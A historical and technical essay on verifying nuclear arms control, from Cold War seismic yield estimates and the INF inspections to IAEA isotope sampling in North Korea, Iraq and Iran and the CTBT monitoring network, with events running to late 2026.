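American officials usually described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 a Pentagon witness told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300.

The Office of Technology Assessment called such statements misleading. If the error is random, the chance that a 300-kiloton test will look like 150 or less is under 1 in 40. The chance is about 1 in 1,600 that two such tests will both look that small, and about 1 in 64,000 that three will. The error is just as likely to make a 300-kiloton test look like 600. A government planning a series of illegal tests could not count on all of them appearing legal.

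A systematic error is more dangerous, because it affects every test in the same way. If the Americans had subtracted too much for the bias, all Soviet tests would have looked too small, and Moscow could have exploited the mistake if it knew about it. Seismologists correct such errors by recording explosions of known yield at a site and using them to work out a formula for it. The treaty's data exchange, which had to wait for ratification, would have included the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area. The United States therefore delayed ratification partly because of an uncertainty that ratification would have reduced. Doubters could fairly reply that the treaty gave the Americans no independent way to check the yields that Moscow reported.

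Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining different kinds of waves. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√n. If each method has a factor of 2, combining two gives a factor of about 1.6, and combining three gives about 1.5. At the Nevada site, where yields were known, combining three kinds of measurement gave a factor of 1.33.

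Official standards also became stricter. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered a factor of two adequate, because they expected to notice a sustained programme of illegal tests and thought a single test would bring little advantage. By the late 1980s the accepted figure was 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that many people believed officials had picked this number because it matched the performance claimed for a new American instrument, CORRTEX.

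### American seismologists near Semipalatinsk

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration declined. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. It provided for three seismic stations near each country's main test site, with joint staff and open data.

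The Americans soon had three stations running around Semipalatinsk. In the first week of September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions in the region. According to *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban* (Cochran, 1989), they wanted to test the stations' sensitivity, find out how well high-frequency waves travelled there, and compare chemical explosions with nuclear ones and earthquakes.

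One of the stations clearly recorded a chemical explosion of only 10 tons from 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at about the same time. A small nearby explosion produces stronger high-frequency waves than a large distant earthquake does, so recording high frequencies could reveal a test that a government had timed to coincide with an earthquake. Seismologists agreed that the new recordings were good but disagreed about how much such data would improve monitoring across the rest of the Soviet Union, where the rock might be different.

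The project showed that the Soviet Union would let American instruments and scientists work close to its most secret test site. Soviet refusal had not always been the obstacle. In 1979 the United States had proposed an American station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet army had intervened in Afghanistan, and new American export controls prevented delivery of the equipment.

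The project had less effect on American policy than on Soviet practice. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop funding tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union also refrained from them and accepted American monitoring. Members may have been responding to the Soviet test halt as much as to the ten-week-old agreement. They dropped the measure that autumn, when the administration promised to submit the 1974 and 1976 treaties to the Senate. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the U.S. Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, although it also complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

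Scientists went ahead without a new treaty. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities, the US Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy set up a joint programme that planned about 20 stations on Soviet soil. Van der Vink worked for that consortium and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, so their account of these years is partly about their own employers' projects.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

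The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface measure how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave. The administration claimed the measured yield would be within a factor of 1.3 of the true yield for tests above 50 kilotons, and proposed using the method at every test above that size.

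With CORRTEX, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate for a test near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. The method also required foreign staff and equipment at each test, and it could not detect secret tests. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismometers would do about as well once the Soviet site had been calibrated, and that CORRTEX could supply the calibration.

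In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured one explosion at the other's test site, first in Nevada and then near Semipalatinsk. CORRTEX measured the American explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists, working from a distance, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials said the test had been below the limit. They were probably right, since 163 is well within a factor of 1.3 of 140. But the Soviet Union could have used the CORRTEX measurement to accuse the United States of a violation, just as the United States had used seismic estimates to accuse the Soviet Union.

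In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions at Semipalatinsk. A station in Norway had recorded seismic waves suitable for estimating the yields of four of the more recent ones, and all four estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures. The next American report on Soviet compliance, in February 1990, no longer described violations as "likely" and stated only that past evidence had suggested some.

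The two governments wrote on-site measurement into new protocols, and the Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990. The experiment helped bring the two old treaties into force, but the limit stayed at 150 kilotons. By van der Vink and Paine's count, the two countries had carried out about 500 tests since 1976. The Bush administration wanted an unspecified period of experience with the new rules before discussing anything stricter.

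Testing ended mostly for political reasons. Two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material in February 1989, and a protest movement in Kazakhstan forced Moscow to start closing its test site there. The last Soviet test took place in October 1990. Russia and France had already paused testing when the US Congress imposed a halt in September 1992.

### Telling one missile from another

The INF Treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead. The two had similar first stages, and the factory at Votkinsk that had built the SS-20 was still building the SS-25, so the Americans worried that SS-20s might leave the factory in SS-25 canisters.

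Early in 1987 the United States demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice, known as "anytime, anywhere" inspection. When Soviet negotiators showed that they might agree, American intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and Washington withdrew the demand that August. The final treaty limited inspections to listed sites. Its complete ban made verification easier, because after the deadline even one missile of a banned type, anywhere, would be a violation.

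At Votkinsk, American inspectors stayed outside the factory and checked what left through the gate. An American X-ray machine called CargoScan was supposed to scan every railcar that left with a missile, to confirm that the missile was intercontinental. Soviet inspectors were stationed outside an American missile plant in Utah on similar terms.

Inspectors had a different instrument, a neutron detector, for former SS-20 bases, where they might find SS-25s. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed it. Plutonium constantly gives off neutrons, which pass through the wall of a missile canister. Three warheads side by side produce a different neutron pattern from one, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart from outside the closed canister. The readings revealed little about the missile's guidance or engines. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*,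 a Sandia paper, this was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons.

Inspections limited to such narrow measurements were easier to accept than a general right of access. The Soviet Union could allow a reading at a gate or beside a canister without opening the factory floor, and the United States could do the same. The sensors eased the trade-off between transparency and security by supplying most of the proof each side needed while exposing much less than general access would have.

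However, the sensors cannot explain the decision to sign, because they were not ready. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991) describes a rush to develop them. Sandia began studying factory-exit monitoring in late 1983 and settled on a design only in late 1986, when the Pentagon gave it three months to build a full-scale demonstration. The United States finished the neutron detector after the treaty was signed in December 1987, and Soviet officials and American export authorities both had to approve it. The two sides did not sign detailed inspection procedures until December 1989. American agencies had funded little research on inspections because decades of Soviet refusals had persuaded them that inspections would never happen, and Soviet policy then changed faster than they could develop the instruments.

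In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether CargoScan, an instrument they had agreed to use, was ready. When a missile left Votkinsk, the dispute became what Lifflander (2015), in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, calls the "Votkinsk missile crisis". He describes it as a rare low point, and the inspections continued.

Sandia Lab News reports that the United States and Russia later approved the same neutron detector for START and New START, where inspectors used it to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. Both sides already knew what the detector could and could not reveal, so they probably had less to negotiate.

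### Who decides what is adequate

Like Woolf, the Office of Technology Assessment treated the final judgement on verification as political. Its 1988 study gave the example of a treaty that requires each party to stay on its own side of a frozen river. How thin the ice must be to deter a crossing depends on the depth of the water and what lies on the far bank.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher developed the political side of this argument in her 1999 book, also called *The Politics of Verification*. She argues that disputes over how much verification is enough are largely disputes about whether to have arms control at all, so better instruments alone cannot settle them. These disputes divide governments internally as well as from each other.

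Van der Vink and Paine accuse the Reagan and Bush administrations of using uncertainty to block a complete test ban. Their strongest evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a ban. Soon after leaving office in 1988, he wrote that some officials regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues", because time spent on an instrument that was useless for monitoring a complete ban would help them resist demands for one. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same. Van der Vink and Paine also point to a conflict of interest, because the agencies that judged whether limits were verifiable opposed further limits.

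The sceptics had a serious case too. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) claimed that officials had avoided confronting Moscow in 1977 by correcting the formula until Soviet tests appeared legal. It added that within a year the Soviet Union was again testing at about twice the limit. A legal 150-kiloton test also produces an apparent yield of nearly twice the limit with a correction of 0.2, but this sequence of events would look suspicious to someone who did not know the geology.

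The sceptics' doubts about precision were better founded. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, held that remote seismology was not accurate enough for effective verification. Pentagon officials argued that accuracy mattered more than it had in 1974, because most Soviet intercontinental missiles now had warheads of around 500 kilotons, and an illegal test of 300 to 450 kilotons could help develop them. The size of the bias in seismic estimates remained uncertain until the two countries exchanged data and measured each other's tests. The sceptics were therefore right to want measurements at the site, although the evidence never supported their charge that the Soviet Union had probably cheated.

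The technical objection to a complete ban was even stronger. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a paper from Livermore, concluded that even a large seismic network inside a country could not be guaranteed to identify every explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment broadly agreed for tests below one or two kilotons, which a government might muffle in a cavity or disguise as mining blasts.

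Coe and Vaynman disagree with Gallagher and blame domestic opposition mostly on inadequate inspections. Their account is hard to reconcile with the late 1980s, when Moscow was offering stations, calibration and a halt to testing, and Washington turned down the halt and the proposed network of 12 stations.

The two governments could also have set a limit anywhere between 150 kilotons and zero. By 1988, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, virtually all experts agreed that tests above 10 kilotons could be monitored well, even if the other side was determined to cheat. The office outlined a treaty that would set the limit at 10 kilotons and lower it as monitoring improved. The two governments never negotiated such a treaty. The Reagan administration's stated policy was that the United States would need to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence.

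## Isotope traces and nuclear safeguards since 1991

A seismometer can detect a nuclear test only after a country has built a bomb. To discover a weapons programme earlier, inspectors have to look for the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this in countries that have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire nuclear weapons. It calls these checks safeguards.

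Until 1991, inspectors mostly checked material that a country had declared, by auditing records, counting fuel and installing seals and cameras. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been enriching uranium in secret, partly at Tuwaitha, a complex they had visited regularly. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that this failure and the North Korean case that followed led to an overhaul of safeguards. The most important result was the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Allison and Herzog note that detection has generally improved in bursts after crises.

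The agency also began environmental sampling, which means collecting dust and measuring the isotopes in it. Chemists had done much the same with bomb debris in 1949, but they had to wait for the wind to carry it to them, whereas inspectors could now wipe dust off the equipment.

### From a cotton swipe to a single particle

Enrichment plants process uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. When a little of it leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms tiny solid particles, which settle on floors, pipes and clothing. Cleaning removes most of them but rarely all.

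An inspector puts on fresh gloves, wipes a surface with a square of cotton about ten centimetres across and seals the cloth in two plastic bags. Technicians pack the cloths in a clean room beforehand, because one speck from another country's plant could lead to a false accusation. The agency then gives each sample a code number and sends it to laboratories that do not know where it came from.

The simplest analysis dissolves everything on the cloth and measures the average enrichment, but this can miss a few highly enriched particles. Suppose a cloth holds 999 particles of natural uranium, with 0.72 per cent uranium-235, and one particle of the same size enriched to 60 per cent. The average is 0.78 per cent, close to the natural level. Analysts therefore also measure particles one at a time.

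Analysts first have to find the particles worth measuring. In one method, they fix the particles in a plastic film and expose it to neutrons in a reactor. The neutrons split uranium-235 atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in the film, so a dense cluster of tracks marks a particle to measure. In another method, they sweep a narrow beam of ions across the particles and analyze the atoms it knocks loose.

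A mass spectrometer then sorts the atoms by weight. It gives them an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply, and detectors count the atoms of each weight. A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs a few trillionths of a gram, but it contains about ten billion uranium atoms, which is plenty to count.

The table shows how the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 changes with enrichment.

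| Uranium-235 | Ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.003 | Waste from an enrichment plant |
| 0.72% | 0.007 | Natural uranium |
| 3.67% | 0.038 | Fuel for power reactors |
| 20% | 0.25 | Lower limit of highly enriched uranium |
| 60% | 1.5 | Close to weapons grade |
| 90% | 9 | Weapons grade |

Particles from the first row are also evidence of enrichment, because uranium with so little uranium-235 hardly ever occurs in nature. A third isotope, uranium-236, forms in reactors, so its presence suggests that the uranium was recycled from used fuel. This can help analysts identify the country that supplied the uranium.

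A particle shows that somebody enriched uranium, but not how much, or whether they did it in the building where the inspector found the particle. A second-hand pump from a foreign plant can leave the same particles as a secret programme.

### Dating plutonium

Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel. To use it in a bomb, a country has to dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. One isotope in it, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so any that inspectors find later has built up since the separation. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, and t is the number of years since separation, then

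R = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

R is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. The formula leaves out the decay of americium itself, which is too slow to matter over a few years.

The date will be too early if the chemists left some americium in the plutonium. If they mixed two batches, it will fall between the dates of the two. Analysts can reduce these errors by taking many samples and checking them against other isotopes. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains relative to plutonium-239, so the separated plutonium should have the same ratio as the traces left in the waste.

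### North Korea's declaration of 1992

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material. It reported separating plutonium only once, in 1990, when it obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant to collect samples, which American laboratories helped to analyze. The americium in the samples indicated that plutonium had been separated in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same batch.

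The samples showed that the declaration was false, but they could not show whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors needed the rest of the waste to work that out, and American satellite photographs showed two places where it might be. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

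The crisis became much more dangerous in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded its reactor and mixed up the fuel rods, destroying evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. The unloaded fuel contained enough plutonium for several more bombs. The United States sought sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring, and in return the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors.

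The samples had started this confrontation, which ended in an agreement. But Washington probably agreed more because it feared several more bombs than because of the dispute over past plutonium, since the agreement put off inspection of the two suspected waste sites for years. The agreement placed limits on a reactor and a large building, which inspectors could easily watch, but did not resolve the dispute over past plutonium that the samples had raised.

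The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, which the monitoring at Yongbyon was not designed to find. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Iraq before 2003

Iraq presented the opposite problem, because by then there was little to find. Coe and Vaynman report that it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The United States had some reason to doubt the suspension, because Iraq had hidden parts of these programmes for years. Inspectors learned of much of what was hidden only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. From then on, American analysts expected Iraq to hide things well, so the lack of evidence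 did little to reassure them.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect his rule, mainly because almost all the obstructed visits were to sites connected with his security. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had the job of concealing the weapons programmes, also guarded his life. The CIA was trying to have him overthrown at the time. It had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts pointed out that fear for the regime might also explain it.

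Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had made 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites. Its teams collected swipe and river-water samples and drove radiation detectors around the country. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The American-led invasion began less than two weeks later. Investigators who followed the troops confirmed his finding.

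Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the transparency-security trade-off, Iraq would have accepted thorough inspections and there would have been no war. They reject the common objection that inspectors can never prove a negative, arguing that enough inspectors could have watched every possible facility all the time and that the American survey after the invasion achieved something similar at modest cost.

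Their explanation of Saddam's behaviour is convincing, but their conclusion about the war is less so. The American survey team did not need his government's permission because that government had already fallen. In the last months before the war, inspectors had much better access, including to a presidential palace, and their nuclear findings were correct, but Washington chose not to wait for more. Isotope measurements also covered only part of the American case for war, because a test for uranium cannot rule out anthrax or nerve gas.

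### Iran and the second-hand centrifuges

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said it had not yet enriched any uranium. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz and at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. Iran had delayed their sampling of the workshop for months and renovated it in the meantime, but enough particles remained for the inspectors to detect.

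That October Iran admitted testing centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, with uranium gas at the workshop. It still denied making highly enriched uranium and said the highly enriched particles had come in on second-hand parts bought abroad. In 2005 Pakistan, where the parts originated, supplied some of its own components for comparison. The agency concluded that the results supported Iran's explanation for most of the particles. The measurements had exposed a false declaration and later weakened the more serious suspicion that Iran had already made uranium close to bomb grade.

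The discovery led first to negotiations. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and it applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003. Iran then resumed enrichment, and in February 2006 the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council. Iran stopped applying the protocol the same month. Over the next four years the Council passed resolutions that imposed sanctions and ordered Iran to stop enriching, but Iran continued.

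### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran signed a nuclear agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, and to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges. Inspectors could visit centrifuge workshops and follow uranium from the mine onwards. Instruments on the pipes at Natanz continuously measured how enriched the gas was, so inspectors did not have to wait for laboratory results.

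The limits and the monitoring depended on each other. American officials estimated that Iran had been two or three months from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, and that the limits would extend this to at least a year. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the limits made a short period of cheating less likely to succeed, and the inspectors made other countries more likely to notice it in time. If either had been missing, the agreement would have been much harder to defend in Washington.

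Politics still determined the timing of the agreement with Iran. Sanctions had sharply reduced Iran's oil income, Iranians had elected a president who promised to negotiate, and the Obama administration had accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. The cost of verification was not much of an obstacle. In September 2025 the IAEA put it at €10.4 million a year for the agreement and the Additional Protocol.

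The agreement broke down because President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump's chief objections were that some limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Critics also complained about access to military sites. Better monitoring might have helped with access, but it could not have resolved the main objections, which concerned what Iran was allowed to do.

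Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it again stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. Two months later it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is closer to weapons grade, about 90 per cent, than it sounds. About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. To reach 60 per cent without losing any of those seven, a plant has to remove about 988 atoms of uranium-238. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove only about four more.

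In January 2023 inspectors found uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Iran's underground plant at Fordow. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation while it was adjusting the machines, and the agency later accepted that this was possible. Inspectors could not tell from a few particles whether Iran had briefly lost control of the process or tested enrichment to a higher level. They also needed operating records and regular visits.

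### How the inspectors lost access

A separate dispute had been growing since 2019, when inspectors found traces of processed uranium at a site Iran had never declared. In August 2020, according to Crisis Group, Iran agreed to let them visit two more suspect sites, where they also took swipe samples. The agency came to believe that the traces were left by a secret programme that ended in the early 2000s, which meant the uranium had stayed detectable for well over a decade. Iran never explained the traces to the agency's satisfaction.

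On 12 June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because of these sites. Iran announced the same day that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and the agency arranged an inspection for 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. Israel must have prepared the attack long before the vote, so the vote can hardly have caused it. The inspectors had left Iran by the end of the month.

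At the time of the attack, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so this stock would be enough for about ten if enriched further. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that the stock had probably survived the bombing.

Negotiators tried several times to restore access. In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, and in November the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after Grossi attended American-Iranian talks in Geneva.

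In June 2026 Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that Tehran would keep the key sites closed until a final deal. On 9 September the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. It had put off this step since June 2025, according to the statement introducing the resolution (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

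The board met again in November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, and that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". By then the agency, which would normally check the highly enriched uranium every month, had been unable to do so for about a year and a half. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the newly declared plant at Isfahan was.

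Satellites have only partly made up for the missing inspectors. In early 2026 the agency used commercial satellite images to observe regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but it could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. Building a bomb is also harder to observe than producing the material for it, and Iran has already finished much of the production.

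### Why Iran keeps the sites closed

Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign ministry as denying any breach and blaming the loss of access on American and Israeli aggression. In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), it also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked the agency to protect its secrets.

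This is a severe form of the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors have to know where the stockpile is to verify it, and an attacker would want the same information. Even an honest agency could not remove that risk if its reports reached governments considering another strike.

Fear of attack does not fully explain why Iran limits inspections, since it had already reduced inspectors' access in 2021, four years before the first strikes. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) lists 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes did not damage, including small research reactors and a waste store. In the months before that June report, inspectors had visited only one of them, Bushehr. Iran may be hiding something, or it may be withholding access to use as leverage in negotiating a final deal. Given the example of Saddam's Iraq, refusal should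 not be treated as proof of a weapons programme, though North Korea's example is a reason to keep the possibility in mind.

### Where a better instrument would have helped

North Korea is the strongest argument for better instruments. The demand for access to the two waste sites led North Korea to announce its withdrawal. Inspectors would not have needed that access if they could have estimated the amount of hidden plutonium from the swipes alone. But a large estimate might have started the same confrontation, or a worse one.

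More sensitive equipment would probably have changed little in Iraq in 2003 or when the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018. Inspectors had reached correct conclusions in both cases, and Washington acted for other reasons. But without monitoring, the United States would probably not have accepted enrichment in Iran in 2015.

In Iran today, the most useful invention might be a sealed device that confirms the amount and enrichment of the uranium without revealing the uranium's location. That would at least partly meet one of Tehran's objections. Iran would still have to let someone attach the device to the right containers, and inspectors would need some way to know that there were no other containers.

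## The test-ban monitoring network and the treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. A worldwide network already monitors for violations, but thirty years later the treaty is not in force, because nine of the countries that must ratify it first have not done so. Since February 2026, the network has also been at the centre of a dispute over whether China secretly tested a bomb in 2020.

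### Twenty years of trials

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. Its instructions barred it from judging whether the resulting system would be good enough for a treaty, so seismologists from East and West could work together without taking a position on a test ban. They kept meeting after test-ban talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain failed in 1980.

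The group ran three large trials. In late 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries reported the times and sizes of the waves they recorded over the telegraph links of the world's weather services. In 1991, 60 stations in 34 countries sent whole recordings to four data centres. Keeping the four centres in agreement took a lot of work, so the experts redesigned the system around one. A core of sensitive stations would send it data continuously, and a larger set would supply recordings on request. The third trial began in January 1995 with a prototype centre near Washington and was still running when the treaty was finished.

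Negotiators had started work on the treaty in January 1994. They adopted most of the group's seismic design and added three other kinds of sensor. New data had overturned the 1958 Geneva experts' conclusions within months. Nothing similar happened after 1996, because seismologists had already tried out the main parts of the network.

But the seismologists had been testing shared networks for a decade before anyone negotiated a treaty that needed one. Their early start probably saved the negotiators a year or more, but governments began negotiating because the Cold War had ended and Russia, France and the United States had paused their tests. They also had a deadline, because in 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended that treaty indefinitely on the understanding that test-ban talks would finish by 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the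 Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

### A ban with no lower limit

The CTBT bans even underground tests too small to detect, which several earlier proposals had exempted. Nobody expected its network to find an explosion of a few tons, but Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, explains that setting a minimum yield would have created a loophole. The United States and the other nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty take the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. They may still carry out subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium but the chain reaction dies out.

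The ban therefore prohibits more than its instruments can check, whereas the treaty Kennedy defended in 1963 was limited to tests that Americans could police. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, point out that the later treaty also contains no agreed definition of a nuclear test. Even with perfect data, two governments might still argue about whether an experiment was legal.

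The talks in Geneva required unanimity but ended without it on 9 August 1996, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). India objected that the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and would take effect only after 44 named countries with nuclear technology, including India, had ratified it. Supporters instead took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

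That rule has kept the treaty out of force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. In 2026 Tonga, which is not one of the 44, became the last Pacific country to ratify, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

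### One explosion, followed through the network

The International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when it is complete. In February 2026, 307 of them were certified and operating, according to CTBTO (2026), the organization in Vienna that runs the network. The plan includes 170 seismic stations and 11 hydroacoustic stations, which record sound in the oceans. Another 60 stations record infrasound, sound too low for people to hear, and 80 collect radioactive particles or gas from the air. Sixteen laboratories analyze the samples.

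On 12 February 2013 North Korea exploded a bomb under a mountain in the north-east of the country. About a minute later the first seismic waves reached Wonju in South Korea, some 440 kilometres away, where the network has an array of seismometers spread over several kilometres.

Software detects such an arrival by comparing the average strength of the ground's motion over a short period with the average over a longer one. The software reports a signal when the ratio passes a set value (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). An array of seismometers improves the ratio. Its instruments record the same wave at slightly different moments, so adding the recordings with the right delays strengthens the wave, while much of the noise cancels out. In theory the gain is the square root of the number of seismometers, so an array of 16 could detect waves a quarter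 as large as the smallest a single instrument can detect. In practice the gain is somewhat smaller.

The next step is association, working out which arrivals came from the same event. The software considers possible places and times, calculates when waves from each would have reached every station, and keeps the combinations that fit the recorded arrivals. Analysts then check the list and add events that the software missed. Kitov reports that about 60 per cent of the events in the final bulletin come from the automatic list. Ninety-four seismic stations recorded the North Korean test in 2013, and governments received the first estimate of its time, place and size in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced it.

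Arrival times also give the location, but automatic estimates can be far off even for a large explosion. When China tested a bomb at Lop Nur, its desert test site, on 10 June 1994, the waves reached six arrays in Europe seven and a half to just over nine minutes later. The automatic system at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, placed the explosion about 290 kilometres from the position American seismologists gave (NORSAR, 1994). A rerun reduced the difference to about 10 kilometres.

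Analysts then have to decide what kind of event it was. Explosions produce strong compressional (squeezing) waves and weaker shear (sideways) waves. At frequencies of a few cycles per second, the ratio of the two clearly separates North Korea's tests from earthquakes in the region. The older comparison with surface waves worked less well there because the early North Korean tests produced larger surface waves than expected, which made them look more like earthquakes. The data centre later revised its rule.

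### Radioactive xenon

Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but analysts need radioactive material to show that the explosion was nuclear. Molten rock traps most of the debris from an underground explosion, but xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep to the surface through cracks. Stations pump air through equipment that separates the xenon and measures its radioactivity.

Almost eight weeks after the 2013 test, a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, detected two forms of radioactive xenon. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about 5.2 days and xenon-131m has one of about 12, so after 55 days about 1 in 1,400 of the original xenon-133 atoms remains, compared with about 1 in 25 of the xenon-131m. The ratio between them gives a rough date for the explosion, as it did with the bomb debris of 1949. The ratio measured at Takasaki fitted an explosion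 more than 50 days earlier.

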